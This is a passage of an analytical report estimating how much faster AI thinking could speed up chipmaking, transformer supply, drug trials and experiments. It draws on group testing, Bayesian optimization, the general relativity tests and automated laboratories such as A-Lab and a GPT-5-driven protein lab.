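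Two of the recent factories built by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, show a similar difference. Its first modern plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. A Japanese plant begun a year later reached production at about the same time. TSMC blamed part of the Arizona delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. The comparison isn't exact because the Arizona plant makes more advanced chips.

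### Power transformers

The quoted wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between power stations and users, can be much longer than the time it takes to make one. According to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a council that advises the US president, average waits rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. Analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

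To build a transformer, workers wind copper coils, stack a core of thin steel sheets, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the result. None of these steps came to take more than twice as long between 2021 and 2024. *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026) notes that the device hasn't fundamentally changed since the 1890s. So at least 70 weeks of the 120-week wait came from demand outrunning the supply of factory slots, materials and skilled workers. The 50-week wait in 2021 also included some queuing.

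Transformer broker Patrick Tarver disputes that there is a shortage. In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, he says he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He attributes long waits to utilities' approved-supplier rules, which he says keep them from considering other manufacturers. Tarver has a commercial interest in this claim, and his figure excludes the time needed to draw and approve the design, so it can't be compared directly with the 128 weeks. But if he is even partly right, some utilities could shorten their wait by changing those rules.

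Each utility orders transformers to its own specifications, so fast AI could help with the drawings. It might also help persuade utilities to accept standard designs, which would let factories produce more. But new factories take time to build. Siemens Energy expects its first US plant for large transformers to start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects to open a larger one by 2028. Gordon thinks the shortage will probably last through 2030.

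### How long does a drug trial have to be?

Drug companies test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group. From 2011 to 2020, phase 1 took an average of 2.3 years, phase 2 took 3.6, phase 3 took 3.3 and the regulator's review took 1.3, for a total of 10.5 years, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association. These averages include planning, recruitment and the gaps between phases, and patients often take the drug for only a small part of that time.

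Some phase 3 trials end after a set number of events, such as heart attacks. With two groups of equal size, the number required is about

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A drug that prevents 30 percent of heart attacks (*h* = 0.7) needs about 330 events. One that prevents 15 percent needs about 1,590, because small effects are harder to tell from chance.

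The length of the trial then depends on how quickly the events occur. Suppose 10 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack each year and 7 percent of treated ones do. The average is 8.5 percent, so 330 events take about 3,900 patient-years. If all the patients join on the same day, a trial with 1,000 patients lasts 4.7 years, one with 4,000 lasts a year, and one with 40,000 lasts five weeks. Choosing patients at higher risk also shortens the trial, though the result may not apply to people at lower risk.

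In practice, patients join gradually. If *a* patients join each year until the trial ends, after *T* years they have contributed about *a* × *T*²/2 patient-years, so

*T* = √(2 × 3,900 / *a*)

A trial that recruits 2,000 patients a year takes about two years. Recruiting ten times as fast shortens it only by a factor of 3.2, to seven or eight months, because the patients who join last contribute little data.

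Adding patients also doesn't make a drug act sooner. If this drug took a year to start preventing heart attacks, the trial with 40,000 patients would stop after five weeks and find no benefit. No trial of the drug could show a benefit in less than a year, even with a million patients.

Other trials have a fixed length. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs, researchers usually measure forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. Three IPF trials of different sizes all last 52 weeks. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast enrolled 1,177 patients (AJMC, 2025). Planned enrollment is about 1,100 for a trial of deupirfenidone, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial*, and 320 for one of rentosertib, a drug designed with AI.

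The trial could be shorter if it enrolled more patients. If a drug slows a steady decline, the difference between the groups grows in proportion to time, while the error in measuring each patient stays about the same. The number of patients needed is then proportional to 1/*T*², where *T* is the length of the trial. A 13-week trial would need 16 times as many patients as a 52-week one, or 5,120 instead of 320. That many would be hard to find for a rare disease. The shorter trial would also miss harms that appear after six months and any later fading of the benefit, so part of the 52 weeks is there to catch these.

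### Surrogate endpoints and adaptive trials

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about and changes sooner. Lung capacity is a surrogate because a higher test result matters to patients only if it means they live longer or breathe more easily. The amount of HIV in the blood is among the most successful surrogates. Once trials had shown that lowering it prevented illness and death, companies could test new HIV drugs in months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill.

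Surrogates have also misled doctors badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but they caused deaths in another way. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

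Finding out whether a surrogate reliably predicts the final outcome requires trials that measure both, and those trials must run until the final outcome can be measured. Trials of later drugs of the same type can then use the surrogate. A drug that works in a new way may have effects that the surrogate doesn't reflect, so the first such drug still needs a long trial.

The drug nerandomilast shows that results can weaken in longer trials. In a 12-week phase 2 trial, it appeared to stabilize patients' lung capacity, according to Healio (2025). Over 52 weeks, it only slowed the decline and didn't significantly reduce the combined rate of flare-ups, hospital admissions and deaths. The US regulator still approved it in October 2025.

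Adaptive trials save time by letting researchers look at the results partway through and drop a dose, add patients or stop, following rules set in advance. The researchers have to set a stricter standard of proof for each look, because testing a useless drug five times at the usual 5 percent level gives about a 14 percent chance of a false success.

The rules can also leave too little evidence. A 1985 trial in Michigan tested a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs. After each result, the rule raised the odds that the next baby would get the better-performing treatment. All eleven babies who got the machine survived, and the only baby who got conventional care died. Many doctors weren't convinced, because only one baby had received conventional care, and there was no clear answer until a British trial of 185 babies gave one in 1996.

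Both shortcuts caused problems for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two phase 3 trials because an interim calculation predicted failure. With the later data included, one trial showed a benefit and the other didn't. The US regulator approved the drug in 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit.

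### Where AI-designed drugs stand

Rentosertib is the clearest test of how much designing drugs faster helps. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The company's own account, *AI Meets IPF* (Springer Nature Communities), gives 30 months from the start of the project to the first clinical tests.

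| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate drug | 2019 to early 2021 | 18 |
| Remaining laboratory and animal work | Early 2021 to early 2022 | 12 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2a began | Early 2022 to June 2023 | About 16 |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Gap before phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 | From September 2026 | At least 12, plus recruitment |

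Insilico found its candidate in 18 months, which is 12 to 30 months faster than the industry average, by its own estimate of two and a half to four years. (*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* uses a slower average, three to five years, which makes the saving larger.) But 25 months passed between the end of phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, and that gap offset most or all of the saving. Companies usually spend such gaps analyzing results, raising money, making more of the drug and talking to regulators. Some of that work is thinking, so fast AI might have saved more time there than in designing the molecule.

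Suppose phase 3 recruitment takes a year, treatment another year, and analysis and review 16 months. Rentosertib would reach patients in early 2030, about 10.4 years after the project began. With ordinary discovery it would have taken 11.4 to 12.9 years, so AI would have made the whole process only 1.1 to 1.24 times as fast. Even if discovery had taken no time instead of 18 months, approval would not come until mid-2028. Even that overstates what faster thinking could save, because chemists spent part of those 18 months making and testing compounds.

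Recruitment may well take longer than a year. The phase 2a trial took nine months to enroll 71 patients at 22 hospitals. At that rate, 320 patients would take more than three years, so Insilico needs many more hospitals or much faster enrollment at each.

The drug may also fail. In phase 2a, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters over 12 weeks in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in the 17 on placebo. The difference is about 119 milliliters, but a rough 95 percent interval calculated from the published error ranges just includes zero. Phase 3 will measure the yearly rate of decline, according to Respiratory Therapy. That is a harder test than a 12-week change. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a similar phase 2a trial in the United States, with 60 patients planned, which should add some evidence.

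Insilico calls its phase 3 trial the first for a drug driven by generative AI. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is further along, with positive phase 3 results in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Other candidates have failed, including BenevolentAI's eczema drug, which proved safe in 2023 but worked no better than a placebo.

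Claims about design times also need checking. In 2019, Insilico's best-known early demonstration produced inhibitors of another enzyme, DDR1, within weeks. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics objected that the timeline left out model development and that the system relied on a lot of existing knowledge about the enzyme.

### Physical minimums and current practice

Most published lead times describe how long buyers or patients can expect to wait today. To estimate how much shorter a wait could be, one can use the fastest comparable case or add up the time each step would take without queues.

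| Process | Current practice | A shorter time with some support | Why it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing an advanced chip | About 13 weeks | 4–7 weeks with no queuing | Assumes that machines are always free |
| Building a chip factory | 736 days in the US | 584 days in Japan | The factories differ |
| Obtaining a large transformer | 128 weeks | 50 weeks, the 2021 average for all transformers | Large units take longer, but the 50 weeks include queuing |
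| Treatment in an IPF phase 3 trial | 52 weeks | 13 weeks with 16 times the patients | Misses late harms and fading benefits |

None of the shorter times is a physical minimum. The fastest case may have had advantages that others can't copy, and it may still include avoidable delays. Adding up the steps assumes today's methods, and a new method could remove some steps.

An Amdahl limit calculated from current lead times therefore applies only while those lead times last. Suppose an engineering team spends 20 weeks designing a substation and then waits 128 weeks for its transformer. Faster thinking alone could make the project at most 1.16 times as fast, even if design became instant. If the wait fell to 50 weeks, its 2021 level, the project would take 70 weeks with design still at human speed, making it 2.1 times as fast.

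## Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's limit assumes that a project needs the same waits however much thinking goes into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that thinking can often replace some of the waiting. They grant that experiments would still take time, but fast minds could use their spare thinking time to find ways of running fewer experiments, or quicker ones. They suggest six:

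| Way to save time | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Get the answer from old data | Checking a new theory of gravity against old records of Mercury's orbit | Nothing, but it works only if the old data are good enough |
| Find a quicker test that is as reliable | A two-hour genetic test for drug-resistant tuberculosis, instead of growing the bacteria for weeks | Years of checking the quick test against the slow one; it misses unfamiliar mutations |
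| Run many quick, unreliable tests at once | Eleven tests that are each right 80 percent of the time; the majority is right 99 percent of the time | Eleven times the materials; it fails if all the tests share the same error |
| Combine tests and untangle the results | Testing a mixture of many people's blood | Mixing can dilute an infection until the test misses it |
| Build faster apparatus | One engineered bacterium that makes every drug on a list, instead of a separate order for each | Designing and testing the bacterium, which is only a proposal |
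| Build something that works whichever guess is right | A satellite clock with a correction that engineers can switch on | Extra parts; it covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already plan more when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release products that don't quite work and fix them later, but the builders of space probes try to get everything right before launch. Probe builders also shake their spacecraft, chill them and run them in vacuum chambers, so they replace some experiments in space with experiments on the ground rather than with thought.

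### How much one test can reveal

Statisticians can estimate how much an experiment will teach them before they run it. They measure uncertainty as entropy, *H*, in bits. If *n* answers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so 1,000 equally likely answers amount to about 10 bits. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the expected information gain as the average amount by which an experiment's result reduces the uncertainty about the answer:

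expected information gain = *H*(answer) − average *H*(answer, given the result)

The average gain also equals *H*(result) − average *H*(result, given the answer). The second term is the noise, or how unpredictable the result would be even to someone who knew the answer. Noise can't be negative, so the average gain can't exceed the entropy of the result, which is at most log₂ *k* for a test with *k* possible outcomes. A yes-or-no test therefore yields at most 1 bit on average, and a test with ten possible outcomes yields at most about 3.3 bits.

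Thinking can't raise this limit, but it can help choose tests that come close to it, and it can use existing evidence to rule out some answers before testing.

Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus and every test takes a week. Testing a single sample gives only 0.011 bits of information on average, because the result will almost certainly be negative. Testing a mixture of 500 samples gives one bit, because either result rules out half of the 1,000. Halving the remaining samples each time identifies the infected sample in 10 tests, but nobody can mix the second pool until the first result arrives.

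A different design avoids the wait by numbering the samples from 1 to 1,000 and writing each number as ten binary digits. Pool 1 gets a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, pool 2 a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on up to pool 10. Sample 613 is 1001100101 in binary, so if it contains the virus, pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 will test positive and the rest negative. Reading each positive as 1 and each negative as 0 gives the infected sample's number in binary.

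| Method | Tests | Rounds | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at a time | Up to 999 | Up to 999 | Up to 19 years |
| Every sample separately, all at once | 999 | 1 | 1 week |
| Repeated halving | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Ten pools, all at once | 10 | 1 | 1 week |

Halving reduces the number of tests, but the calendar time depends only on the number of rounds, which running the tests at the same time reduces. The ten pools reduce both, but they work only if exactly one sample is infected. If samples 1 and 2 both contain the virus, the pools give the same results as if only sample 3 did.

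In practice, testers often compromise by using two rounds. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the idea to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed screening American soldiers for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples, then testing each soldier in a positive pool separately. For 1,000 samples with two infected, this takes at most about 90 tests. Any method needs at least 19 yes-or-no tests to guarantee telling apart the 499,500 possible pairs. *Optimal group testing* (2019) proves that a better two-round design can get close to the minimum when there are very many samples and few are infected.

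Real testing also takes more tests than the ideal minimum. A test that is wrong 10 percent of the time yields at most 0.53 bits of information, which raises the minimum from 10 tests to 19 in the example with one infected sample. The ten-pool design also puts drops from the same sample in up to nine pools. If each sample has only enough blood for two pools, testers can arrange the samples in a 32-by-32 grid and pool each row and each column, which takes 64 tests. A formula in *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (2017) gives a minimum of about 63 for that case. Aldridge and colleagues report that when at least 36.9 percent of samples are infected, no pooling scheme that has to be certain of the answer beats testing everyone separately.

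Running experiments in fewer rounds can raise the speed-up well above the Amdahl limit. Suppose a biologist takes 100 days to do ten of the ten-day cell experiments one after another. An AI thinking a hundred times faster would need just over 70 days. If it found a way to run them in two rounds of five, it would need just over 14 days, which is seven times as fast as the biologist. Some of that gain comes from the plan, since a biologist who used it would finish in 44 days.

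Planning every test in advance is usually harder than it was in the blood example. The testers could plan all ten pools at the start because they had a complete list of possible answers. In research, the first result often suggests an explanation that nobody had listed, and then researchers can't plan the second round until they have finished the first.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing each round of experiments using the results of earlier ones. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, used it at the drug company Roche to look for good conditions for chemical reactions. The procedure has five steps:

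1. Chemists list the ingredients and temperatures worth trying. For one nickel-catalyzed reaction, this gave 120,000 combinations, or 88,000 after they removed those that would boil the solvent.
2. Software picks 96 combinations spread widely over the list, and a robotic system tests them on one plate.
3. A statistical model uses the results to predict the yield of every combination, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
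4. A scoring rule picks the next 96, favoring combinations with a high predicted yield or high uncertainty.
5. The chemists repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop improving or the money runs out.

A simple scoring rule adds the predicted yield to a multiple of its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60 percent, give or take 5, for one combination and 45 percent, give or take 20, for another. The first has the higher predicted yield, but if the rule adds twice the uncertainty, the scores are 70 and 85. The rule then picks the second combination, because testing it would reveal more. Roche's software used a more complicated rule that also favored reactions that made fewer by-products.

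Two plates designed by chemists gave yields of at most about 5 percent. The software's first plate reached 51 percent and its fifth reached 76 percent. But the software had no results to learn from when it designed the first plate, so it only spread its choices widely. The chemists had run every reaction twice, so their two plates covered only 96 different combinations, and they had chosen less effective nickel compounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching more broadly, and the later rounds added the remaining 25 points. Before the last plate, the chemists told the software to concentrate on the most promising conditions.

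Sin and colleagues took four weeks to find a better process for a palladium-catalyzed reaction used to make a drug ingredient. The existing process had taken six months to develop, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the projects differed in more than how the experiments were chosen. The chemists ran four plates of experiments, which covered about 1 percent of 39,600 combinations. Each plate takes about a week of laboratory work and analysis, according to *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026), so faster thinking could have saved little of the four weeks. To finish sooner, the chemists would have needed to run fewer plates or complete each one faster.

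*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes another case, in which chemists used Bayesian optimization to choose 107 of 4,500 possible catalyst mixtures to test. They raised the best yield from 71 to 88 percent. Random choices reached 75 percent, so the method accounts for about 13 of the 17 points gained. In another test described in the review, Bayesian optimization was, on average, more efficient than expert chemists and engineers.

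Laboratories can already get these savings with ordinary software. The method can't find a good catalyst that nobody listed, so a fast AI would add to the savings mainly in step 1, by working out which ingredients to list.

### Simulation

A simulation replaces an experiment with a calculation, so it runs faster on a faster computer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AIs that learn to control robots using simulation alone. In 2018, for example, OpenAI trained software to turn a block with a robot hand by giving it about a hundred years of simulated practice in 50 hours. The laws of motion for solid objects are well known, but the developers didn't know the exact friction and weights, so they varied them at random until the software worked across the whole range.

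Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* names three limits on long-range prediction: uncertain data, an uncertain model, and too little computing time. Faster thinking directly relieves only the lack of computing time.

Uncertain data limit forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather, and they are also a serious problem in biology. Suppose a model of a cell includes 20 reaction rates that nobody has measured, and each has ten plausible values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to try at a billion a second. Many combinations may behave alike, in which case the simulation can show which few rates are worth measuring, but someone still has to measure them.

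A model can also fail outside the range where people have checked it. In 1954, American physicists expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. A more careful calculation with the same assumption would have given the same wrong answer. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and for decades relied largely on simulation to assess its weapons, but its scientists could check their models against more than a thousand earlier explosions.

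### General relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein's theory of gravity as their main example of getting answers from old data. They write that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, and that the delay didn't block any real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit.

Counting eight years from 1911 to 1919 overstates the wait between Einstein's full theory and its test. In 1911 he had only a preliminary theory, which predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His full theory of November 1915 doubled that figure, and astronomers measured the bending three and a half years later, during an eclipse in May 1919. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) also describes expeditions to observe an eclipse from Crimea in August 1914, which failed because of the war and bad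 weather. An accurate measurement then would have contradicted Einstein's prediction more than a year before he corrected it.

The old data were about Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy since the 1850s. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the movement in 1913 from a draft of the new theory and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the draft, a decision Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational. His final theory gave the full 43 arcseconds.

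Mercury's orbit had therefore not led anyone to the right theory in half a century. Many astronomers had explained it with an unseen planet, Vulcan, and were still looking for that planet during an eclipse in 1908. But once Einstein had the final theory, the match was good evidence, because the theory had no number that could be adjusted to fit. Suppose a wrong theory could equally well have predicted anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds. Astronomers at the time put the true figure at 45, give or take 5, so a wrong theory would have had a 10 percent chance of landing in that range. On that assumption, the match makes the odds in favor of the theory ten times better. A physicist who had started out at 100 to 1 against would then have been at 10 to 1 against, and would still have had good reason to want another test.

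The 1919 eclipse tested a new part of general relativity, because half of the predicted bending of starlight comes from the curvature of space. The theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds. One British team measured 1.60, give or take 0.31, on the island of Príncipe, and another measured 1.98, give or take 0.12, in Brazil. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the results agreed "precisely" with the theory, which is too strong, because the Brazilian figure is 13 percent above the prediction. But that figure clearly rules out 0.875, the bending expected without the curvature of space.

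The astronomers also discarded blurred images from a second telescope in Brazil, which had given 0.93, according to *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020). Some people later suspected them of bias, but a 1979 analysis of the same images with modern equipment gave 1.55, plus or minus 0.34. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) also defends the accuracy of the original work.

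Further tests mattered after 1919. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory that gave the right bending of light and the right orbits but no gravitational redshift, a change in the color of light as it climbs away from a mass. Physicists first measured the redshift reliably in 1960. Will partly blames the lack of convincing tests for a decline in interest in general relativity from the 1920s to the 1960s. This is evidence that waiting for tests blocked some progress, although Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that better reasoners wouldn't have lost interest.

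Their example of building for either possibility also needs correcting. They write that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* describes a single clock, aboard the test satellite NTS-2 in 1977, with a correction that engineers could switch on. The engineers let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, during which it gained 38 microseconds a day. The rate differed from Einstein's prediction by only about four parts in a trillion, according to APS's *Matters of Gravity*, a physics newsletter. The engineers could easily prepare for both possibilities because one component covered them, but a doctor with ten theories of a disease can't simply give the patient all ten drugs.

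General relativity is an unusually favorable case. Astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit precisely, one law covers every planet, and physicists can check the theory's predictions with pen and paper. Biologists rarely have all these advantages. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, for example, still needed trials.

Old data also have to be precise enough to distinguish between the theories. The blogger titotal examines Yudkowsky's earlier claim that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. It might, but the frames couldn't show that general relativity was better than Newton's theory, because the two differ by less than one part in a billion for a falling apple, far too little for a webcam to record.

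### What speed alone can do

An AI that thinks faster than a person, but no better, could use many of these methods, since pooling designs are in textbooks and Bayesian optimization runs on existing software. Calculating the expected information gain can take a lot of computation. With the simplest general method, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much. A fast AI with enough computing power could do much of this during a week's wait. But Rainforth and colleagues warn that the calculation is only as good as the model of the experiment behind it, and that a rule of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

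Learning more from the same data is harder to achieve by thinking faster. Sotala attributes the ability to predict well from few observations to the quality of thought. Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity from his first idea in 1907, mostly by thinking. If he had thought a hundred times faster, he might have needed a month. An average physicist thinking at that speed would have had 800 years of thinking time in those eight years, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough.

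Extra thinking time is also less useful without feedback. Sotala cites research in which weather forecasters and chess masters became experts, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did not. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and people who practice without such feedback can just repeat their mistakes. A fast AI waiting for a cell culture gets no new results until the cells have grown. If it has misunderstood how the cells work, it may spend the wait planning the wrong experiment.

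## How much do automated laboratories shorten the work?

Better planning reduces the number of experiments, and robots can reduce the time each one takes. A self-driving laboratory combines the two. A program proposes an experiment, robots prepare and run it, instruments measure the result, and the program uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Eve, a robotic system for drug discovery, with establishing this design. The loop runs day and night and saves the time people would spend handling samples and deciding what to do next, but the robots' work and the chemical reactions still take time.

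Qin, Wu and colleagues timed a very simple loop in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026). A robot mixed food coloring and water to match the amount of light that a hidden mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures one at a time in three runs, and a Bayesian optimizer chose them in three others. Claude took an average of 19 seconds to choose a mixture, and the robot and the light meter then took about four and a half minutes. A run of 48 mixtures lasted about 3.9 hours, and instant planning would have cut that to 3.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.07.

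If a person operating the same robot took ten minutes over each choice, the run would last 11.6 hours. Claude makes the run about three times as fast, and instant planning would make it 3.2 times as fast, so most of the possible gain from faster thinking has already happened.

Choosing better mixtures saved more time than choosing them faster could have. Claude matched the first target with its 10th mixture and the optimizer with its 21st, a difference of about 50 minutes. On the second target, Claude needed 23 mixtures and the optimizer 34. On the third, Claude needed 11 and the optimizer failed to find a match in 48. But each method had only one run per target, and the optimizer had to start with 12 random mixtures, while Claude chose to start with an even mixture and the four pure liquids.

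### The mobile robotic chemist and A-Lab

Two earlier laboratories made the idea well known. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved around a laboratory, looking for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments with ten variables and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. The system handled 16 samples in parallel, according to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, so it finished a batch about every four and a half hours. If each sample had been run alone and taken as long as a batch, the experiments would have taken about four months.

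A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe 17 days in which it tried 353 recipes for 57 target materials. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients, and robots mixed, baked and X-rayed them. If the first recipes failed, a second program suggested new ones based on the reactions seen so far. For a recipe that bakes at 900°C, the main steps take these times:

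| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mixing the powders with ethanol | 9 minutes |
| Heating slowly to 300°C | 2.3 hours |
| Heating from 300°C to 900°C | 40 minutes |
| Holding at 900°C | 4 hours |
| Final cooling outside the furnace | 10 minutes |
| X-ray scan | 8 minutes |

Each recipe takes 7.4 hours, not counting drying, grinding and the initial cooling inside the furnace. Heating and holding take 94 percent of that time, so even if planning, mixing and scanning were instant, each recipe would still need about seven hours in the furnace.

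Even the four-hour hold was short for this kind of chemistry. A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and slow reactions hindered 11 of those. The researchers later made two of them by regrinding the samples by hand and baking them at higher temperatures.

The feedback loop also contributed less than the robots did. Of the 36 materials that A-Lab made, 30 came from the first recipes, which relied on published work. Only six needed the feedback loop.

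The original paper reported 41 successes out of 58 targets and described the compounds as new. Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" and began working with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. They and their colleagues concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, partly because many of the products were probably known compounds with a less regular arrangement of atoms. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that the materials were new to the laboratory's software but "not necessarily new to science." Of the 41 reported successes, they confirmed 36, called four inconclusive and dropped one whose target the software had seen in training.

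The robots took 17 days to produce the results, but the correction came about two years after the paper. Much of the work in between was reinterpreting existing X-ray data, which a fast and careful mind could have done almost immediately. Faster thinking could not have settled the four inconclusive cases, because X-rays alone can't distinguish the targets from other known compounds.

A-Lab is still running, and an AI agent now interprets its results and proposes experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At its 2023 rate of 21 recipes a day, a person would need almost five days per recipe. That is believable if the person bakes one sample at a time, but people can also bake eight samples in a furnace at once. The 100-fold figure probably compares rates of output,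 so it doesn't mean that any single result arrives 100 times sooner.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used the language model GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The method mixes DNA and various chemicals with an extract of broken-up bacteria. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, which robots in Boston prepared, incubated and measured. Incubation usually took 20 hours. GPT-5 then took about an hour to analyze the results and propose the next round, according to Scientific American.

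OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration." The project it describes completed six rounds in six months. GPT-5's thinking took about six hours, and the six 20-hour incubations took five days in total. If a human team had needed a week to plan each round, the project would have taken about seven and a half months, so GPT-5 would have made it only about 1.2 times as fast.

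Most of the six months went to other things. The robots processed 480 plates on machines they shared with other projects. Ginkgo's staff also reformulated liquids that the machines couldn't dispense accurately, bought extra chemicals GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The last three rounds used about as many plates as the first three but took two months instead of four. A faster GPT-5 in the same role would have saved hours, while an AI that could take over the staff's planning might have saved weeks.

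The best recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 that another group had reported. GPT-5 doesn't deserve all the credit, as *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) also notes. By the paper's figures, a liter of the new mixture costs about $390 less than a liter of the old one. About $330 of that saving comes from using less bacterial extract and DNA, which the standard protocol fixed at the same amounts for every mixture. GPT-5 found chemicals that helped the smaller amounts produce 27 percent more protein, but the improved extract and DNA may also have contributed. The cost comparison also relies on the other group's published figures, not on a side-by-side test.

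### What an acceleration factor counts

Researchers often describe the benefit of these laboratories with an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach some result divided by the number the new method needs. The formula doesn't include time. In an example from *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, one method needs 40 samples to do as well as another does with 20, so the factor is 2.

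*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published estimates of the factor by which automated laboratories reduce the number of experiments needed, compared with a reference method. The estimates ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Only 7 of the 33 came from comparing two sets of new physical experiments, while 19 came from replaying old data and 7 from computer models. The reference method was usually random choice, and sometimes a regular grid or another algorithm. Only two of the comparisons involved people's choices, and both gave a factor of 1.3. A factor of 6 over random choice therefore doesn't show that an automated laboratory needs a sixth as many experiments as a good chemist.

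The factor also depends on the target the researchers choose. In one study of a structure's toughness, the optimizer was 18 times as efficient as a grid search if the goal was to match the best result on the grid, and 56 times if the goal was to match the optimizer's own best result. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes* gives a factor of about 10 for finding the best electrolyte and 6 for getting within 1.5 percent of it. The advantage over random choice was negligible when the target was 95 percent of the best performance.

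How much calendar time a given factor saves depends on how many experiments can run at once. Suppose each experiment takes four hours, and an optimizer needs 20 experiments where random choice needs 120, a factor of 6.

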